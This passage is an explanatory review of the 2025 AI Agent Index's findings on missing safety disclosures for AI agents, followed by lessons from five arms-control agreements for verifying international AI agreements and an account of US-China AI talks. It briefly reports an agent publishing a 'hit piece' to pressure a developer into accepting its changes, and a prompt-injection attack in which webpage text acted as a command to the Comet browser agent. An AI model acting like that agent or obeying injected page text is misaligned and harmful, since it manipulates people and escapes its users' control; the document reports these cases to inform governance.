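Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rebuilt the survey around 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Gerovitch is not one of the nine authors, five of whom had worked on the 2024 edition. They released the new edition in February 2026 and published a peer-reviewed version that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

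The AI Agent Index started from 95 candidates, found largely with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and it had to handle general tasks without programming. The 30 that qualified are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own work.

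Each agent has 45 fields, four of which record why it qualified. "None found" now means that no public information was found, and "None" means a confirmed absence, which fixes the worst ambiguity of the 2024 cards. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields across all agents. The 240 safety fields made up 18% of the total but accounted for 135 (59%) of the gaps.

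The figure of 135 needs some care because the eight safety fields measure different things, including capability benchmarks and known security incidents. The incident field may be empty for an agent that has never had an incident, while the entry for Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight fields, lists a cyber espionage campaign there.

The AI Agent Index found no public internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the Index's site, those four were among the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

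The count of four may be too high. In a case study, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated system card, the document in which a developer reports its evaluations. Claude Code's entry may explain the discrepancy, because the evidence it cites is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that Claude Code runs on.

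Evaluating only the model can miss dangers that come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. Staufer gave an example in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). The software developer Scott Shambaugh reported that an agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to an open-source project. Someone claiming to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects. A chatbot could have written the same article, but a person would have had to publish it.

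Responsibility for testing is also hard to assign. Almost all the indexed agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and most of their developers don't control the underlying model. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, each customer also configures its own agents without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every use. HubSpot discloses that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but not what methods the firm used or what it found.

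Browser agents were highly autonomous, but their developers disclosed little about them. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user can only watch. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, rated at levels 4 to 5, works alone once a user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of Comet. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious webpage could act as a command to Comet, an attack called prompt injection.

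Website owners had little protection. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and does not have to obey robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself.

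These findings share some limits with the 2024 edition. They rely on public information, now in English and Mandarin, and leave out specialised and internal agents. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that this may reflect a lack of public documents rather than a lack of safeguards. Only 23% of companies replied, with substantive comments for just four agents.

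### How others read the results

Accounts of the 2025 edition have tended to claim more than its findings support. Gizmodo's headline, *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online, With Few Guardrails in Place*, treats missing disclosures as missing safeguards, although Staufer and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* has a more accurate title, but accuses developers of "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that the evidence exists.

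The Cambridge announcement also has figures that the authors have since revised. In the revised paper, the number of empty fields rose from 198 to 227, and the number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. The announcement listed browser agents as the worst documented, with 64% of safety fields missing. Enterprise agents are now the worst documented, with 66% missing, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%.

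### Why the two editions are not a trend

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Coding-only agents | Included | Excluded |
| Sign of public or commercial importance | Not required | Required |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Systems with public internal safety results | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (16.7%) |

A change in which systems qualify for the index could by itself explain why the disclosure rate in the last row more than doubled in a year. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of the original 67 systems came from large companies, including all five with published results, dropping the other 47 would raise the rate from 7.5% to 25% with no new disclosures.

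The standard for counting an evaluation also changed. The 2024 card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet cites an addendum to a model's documentation as its safety evaluation, while the 2025 rules don't count tests of a model alone unless the developer relates them to the agent. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, nine fields stayed the same, 16 were derived from old fields, 16 were new and eight were deleted. The fall in replies can be explained by the new criteria, which favoured large companies, whereas academic teams had answered at a high rate in 2024.

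Staufer and colleagues call their edition a revision rather than a repeat, and offer it as a baseline for later comparisons. It can serve as a baseline only if the next edition keeps the same rules, fields and agents.

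## What five security agreements suggest for agreements on AI

The AI Agent Index could record only what developers chose to publish. Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI would face a similar problem, since each would want to know what the others had not disclosed. Checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it is called verification. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons in five international agreements on dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful uses and military or other harmful uses.

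Gerovitch, then a fellow at Cambridge, is the third of the paper's six authors. One web copy shows the title of a companion paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which Gerovitch did not co-write.

### The five agreements

Wasil and colleagues worked from published accounts. The table condenses their descriptions.

| Agreement | Purpose | Powers | Governance | Case of non-compliance |
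|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states are not building nuclear weapons | Inspects facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council | Board of 35: 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, 22 filled by election | Iran hid a nuclear programme until 2002 |
| START treaties, from 1994 | Reduce US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons | Mutual inspections, satellite monitoring and data exchange | Joint commission that decides by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
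| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 1997 | Eliminate chemical weapons | Routine and short-notice inspections; can suspend a member's rights | Council of 41 with fixed numbers from each region, including states with advanced chemical industries | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Make exports of arms and dual-use goods more transparent | Members agree lists of goods to control and exchange information; no inspections | Consensus of all members | Russia blocked updates to the lists |
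| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Ban biological weapons | Members report on their own laboratories and outbreaks; no inspections | Review conference every five years and a support unit of three staff | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |

Russia's conduct in the Wassenaar Arrangement is a doubtful example of non-compliance. The arrangement is voluntary and its members decide by consensus, so a member that refuses to update a list is using its rights. The START treaties fit the paper's theme only loosely, because they limit warheads and missiles that were military from the start.

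### Detecting, confirming and punishing violations

The paper's first lesson is that verification is essential, and Wasil and colleagues call inspection powers "vital" to the IAEA and the OPCW. Their own cases support a narrower claim, since a violation has to be noticed, confirmed and acted on, and inspectors did much better at confirming violations than at noticing them.

An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors had been visiting the sites Iran declared, which did not include the hidden ones. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

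Wasil and colleagues say that Biopreparat went undetected because the convention lacked verification. Inspectors might have found a programme that large, but the Iranian case shows that they can also miss one. An agreement on AI would therefore need both inspectors and safe ways for insiders to report violations. Inspections may also have deterred some countries from starting programmes, but a study of known violations can't measure that effect.

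The inspectors' work in Iran became important after the exposure. Other countries had reason to doubt the opposition group because it wanted to bring down the Iranian government. IAEA inspectors investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency reported the breach to the Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention had no body that could have investigated the defectors' claims and reported a breach.

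The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one of another member at short notice, and the accused state can't refuse. Wasil and colleagues list this power among those that played "crucial roles" in the agreements' effectiveness. Yet no member had ever requested a challenge inspection when the paper appeared, so any effect the power had came through deterrence.

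Enforcement failed even where the facts were clear. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. OPCW inspectors gained cooperation only when new authorities replaced Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024.

Iran did face sanctions, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in return for relief. Accurate verification did not preserve the deal. The United States left in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran then began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened.

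Since 2025 the inspectors have lost much of their access too. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September.

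The value of better detection depends on how often detected violations are confirmed and penalized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of violations are detected, inspectors confirm 90% of those, and 20% of confirmed violations lead to a penalty. Then about 14% of all violations lead to a penalty (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2). Detecting every violation would raise that only to 18%, while doubling the share of confirmed violations that lead to a penalty would raise it to 29%.

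Wasil and colleagues include enforcement among their lessons and ask how far an AI institution should depend on the Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes, so the Council could not punish either one. If one violated the agreement, the other would have to respond on its own, for example by withdrawing from the agreement or restricting trade.

### Votes, benefits and new technology

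Wasil and colleagues observe that these institutions reserve influence for technically advanced states while representing different regions. They suggest that a broad AI agreement could reserve influence for the leading AI powers in the same way.

Voting rules can matter more than who has a seat. A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council (31 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a single member can block the addition of a product to a control list. Russia's obstruction has pushed other countries to impose export controls outside the arrangement. An AI agreement that required consensus to list a new kind of chip would be open to the same obstruction.

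A treaty between two countries avoids a vote among many, but a dispute over another issue can end it. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended New START, the latest START treaty with the United States. Both countries said they would keep to its limits on warheads and launchers, but without inspections neither could fully check that the other did. New START, which Asia Times described as their last remaining bilateral nuclear arms control agreement, expired in February 2026 with no successor in force.

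Agreements also have to keep up with technology. Wasil and colleagues point to New START's trouble with hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention's trouble with synthetic biology. They say little about what went wrong in either case, but the convention's review schedule alone would be a problem for an agreement on AI. Its latest review conference opened in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and on a five-year cycle the next would fall in late 2027.

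They recommend a strong technical staff who can interpret tests of AI models and spot new ways to cheat. They also expect an agency that only does policing to have trouble recruiting such people. American planners had the same worry about nuclear inspectors in 1946.

Countries may also join an agreement for the benefits they receive. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could share beneficial applications. Sharing carries a risk that their paper does not discuss. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) judges that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. The programme also produced much of the system that now restrains them. An AI agreement could reduce the risk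 by letting members use a model while keeping its weights on guarded servers.

### Why the United States rejected biological weapons inspections

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues give two different reasons. In their case study, they write that the United States thought the measures were too weak, and they quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, who objected that a violator could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". In their summary and lessons, they instead cite concern about proprietary information.

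The record supports both points. In his July 2001 statement to the negotiators, Mahley argued that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. But the paper misidentifies who drafted the protocol. It names VEREX, a group of experts who studied possible measures in the early 1990s, but a later body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated the text.

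The omission matters because the objections call for opposite remedies. A government that thinks inspections would catch too little will want inspectors to go to more places and see more, while one that worries about exposing its secrets will want them to see less. In their lessons, Wasil and colleagues use the episode only to illustrate the worry about secrets.

Both objections would probably come up over AI. Inspectors might want access to code and data centres, while governments would want to protect model weights and new algorithms. Safeguards that let auditors inspect a model without copying it would help with secrecy, but they would not help inspectors find an undeclared data centre. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that could help with both problems by automatically alerting an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or network patterns. The alert would reveal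 less than a visit, but inspectors would still need to know that all the important chips had the hardware and that nobody had tampered with it.

### How much five cases can establish

Wasil and colleagues looked for agreements on dual-use technologies, but they do not explain why they chose these five. Vermeer explains that nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering were chosen because influential people had already proposed governing AI on the model of each, and because the four differ in important ways. Those reasons don't make the four a representative sample, but they help a reader see how the choice might bias the conclusions.

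A single case can refute a general claim. The case of Iran refutes the idea that a country with inspectors can't hide a nuclear programme, and that of Syria refutes the idea that proof of a violation brings punishment. Negotiators can also use such cases as a list of failures to plan for.

The five cases can't show how often inspections work. Wasil and colleagues looked for suspected non-compliance in every agreement, so they wrote much less about when and why members complied. The cases also can't isolate the effect of inspections. The biological and chemical treaties differ in whether they have inspectors, but also in age and in how easy the weapons are to hide. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ with the same equipment used to make vaccines. A stronger test would compare many agreements with and without inspections, including those with no known violations.

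The paper's claim that effective verification will "likely be a necessary foundation" for an AI agreement is still reasonable, since rivals have little reason to give up an advantage if they can't verify that others are complying. That reasoning doesn't depend much on the five cases.

### Disputes over the nuclear comparison

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have proposed an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Wasil, the paper's lead author, discussed the idea cautiously in the Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear danger obvious before governments created the IAEA, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a comparable disaster. An agency also can't replace the support of powerful states, and compliance tends to rise and fall with relations between them.

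Wasil does not conclude that such an agency would be useless. An agreement would not have to last for ever. It could give a joint international laboratory 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build very advanced AI safely. A treaty that broke down after 30 years might therefore have done its job, unless the laboratory needed longer.

Vermeer is more concerned with what inspectors would inspect. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on things that people can count or observe, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions, and they worked better than many expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. AI development, by contrast, produces weights and code, which are easy to copy. The American government tried to control encryption software, another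 digital product, and eventually failed.

Vermeer therefore suggests that the nuclear model may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop would have more in common with genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific bodies agreed on rules.

Advanced chips are the obvious physical asset, and some proposals would have an agency track them much as the IAEA tracks uranium. The comparison works best for training, because the largest models need many chips in one or a few places. It is weaker once a model exists, because others can run the model without the chips that trained it if a thief copies the weights or the developer publishes them.

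Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, raise the political objection that IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. They also know of no clear case in which great powers agreed to limit work on an important military technology that had no substitute. Secrecy makes the problem worse for AI used in cyber warfare, because a digital weapon loses most of its value when a rival learns how it works, whereas an inspector can count artillery shells without making them less effective.

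START I is a partial counterexample. It placed foreign inspectors at certain facilities around the clock, where they could check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. But those inspectors were counting weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. None of the five agreements clearly refutes the claim about development, since the major powers that gave up chemical and biological weapons could still rely on nuclear ones.

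Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three main options. A non-proliferation agreement with rules on use has the strongest precedent, but it would leave the leading powers free to continue development. Verified limits on development would cover more of the risk but require intrusive monitoring. An international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI, would need less monitoring but could require countries to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

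Other critics would drop the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That is a good reason not to wait for a treaty before regulating AI in medicine or banking. The argument is less persuasive for military AI, because no domestic regulator can bind another country's armed forces.

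### Where US-China talks on AI stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but as of early December 2026 they have announced no agreement that includes verification. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that delegations in Beijing were planning a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

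At a September summit in Washington, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The governments' accounts of the deal also differed slightly in wording, though the commitments matched. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI".

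Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrower one, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which would leave smaller operations to machines.

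Bessent described the agreement in an interview with CNBC, according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi and President Biden had reached a similar agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Of the five agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention most resembles this arrangement, because it too combines a promise with voluntary exchanges of information. The military promise would also be unusually hard to verify. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer considered the decision carefully, approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds or had no part in it. The incident channel requires much less of both governments, and it could still help in a crisis if they agree on when to use it.

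Competition continues alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding, though a separate dispute did stop cooperation under New START. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also settle the future of their tariff truce.
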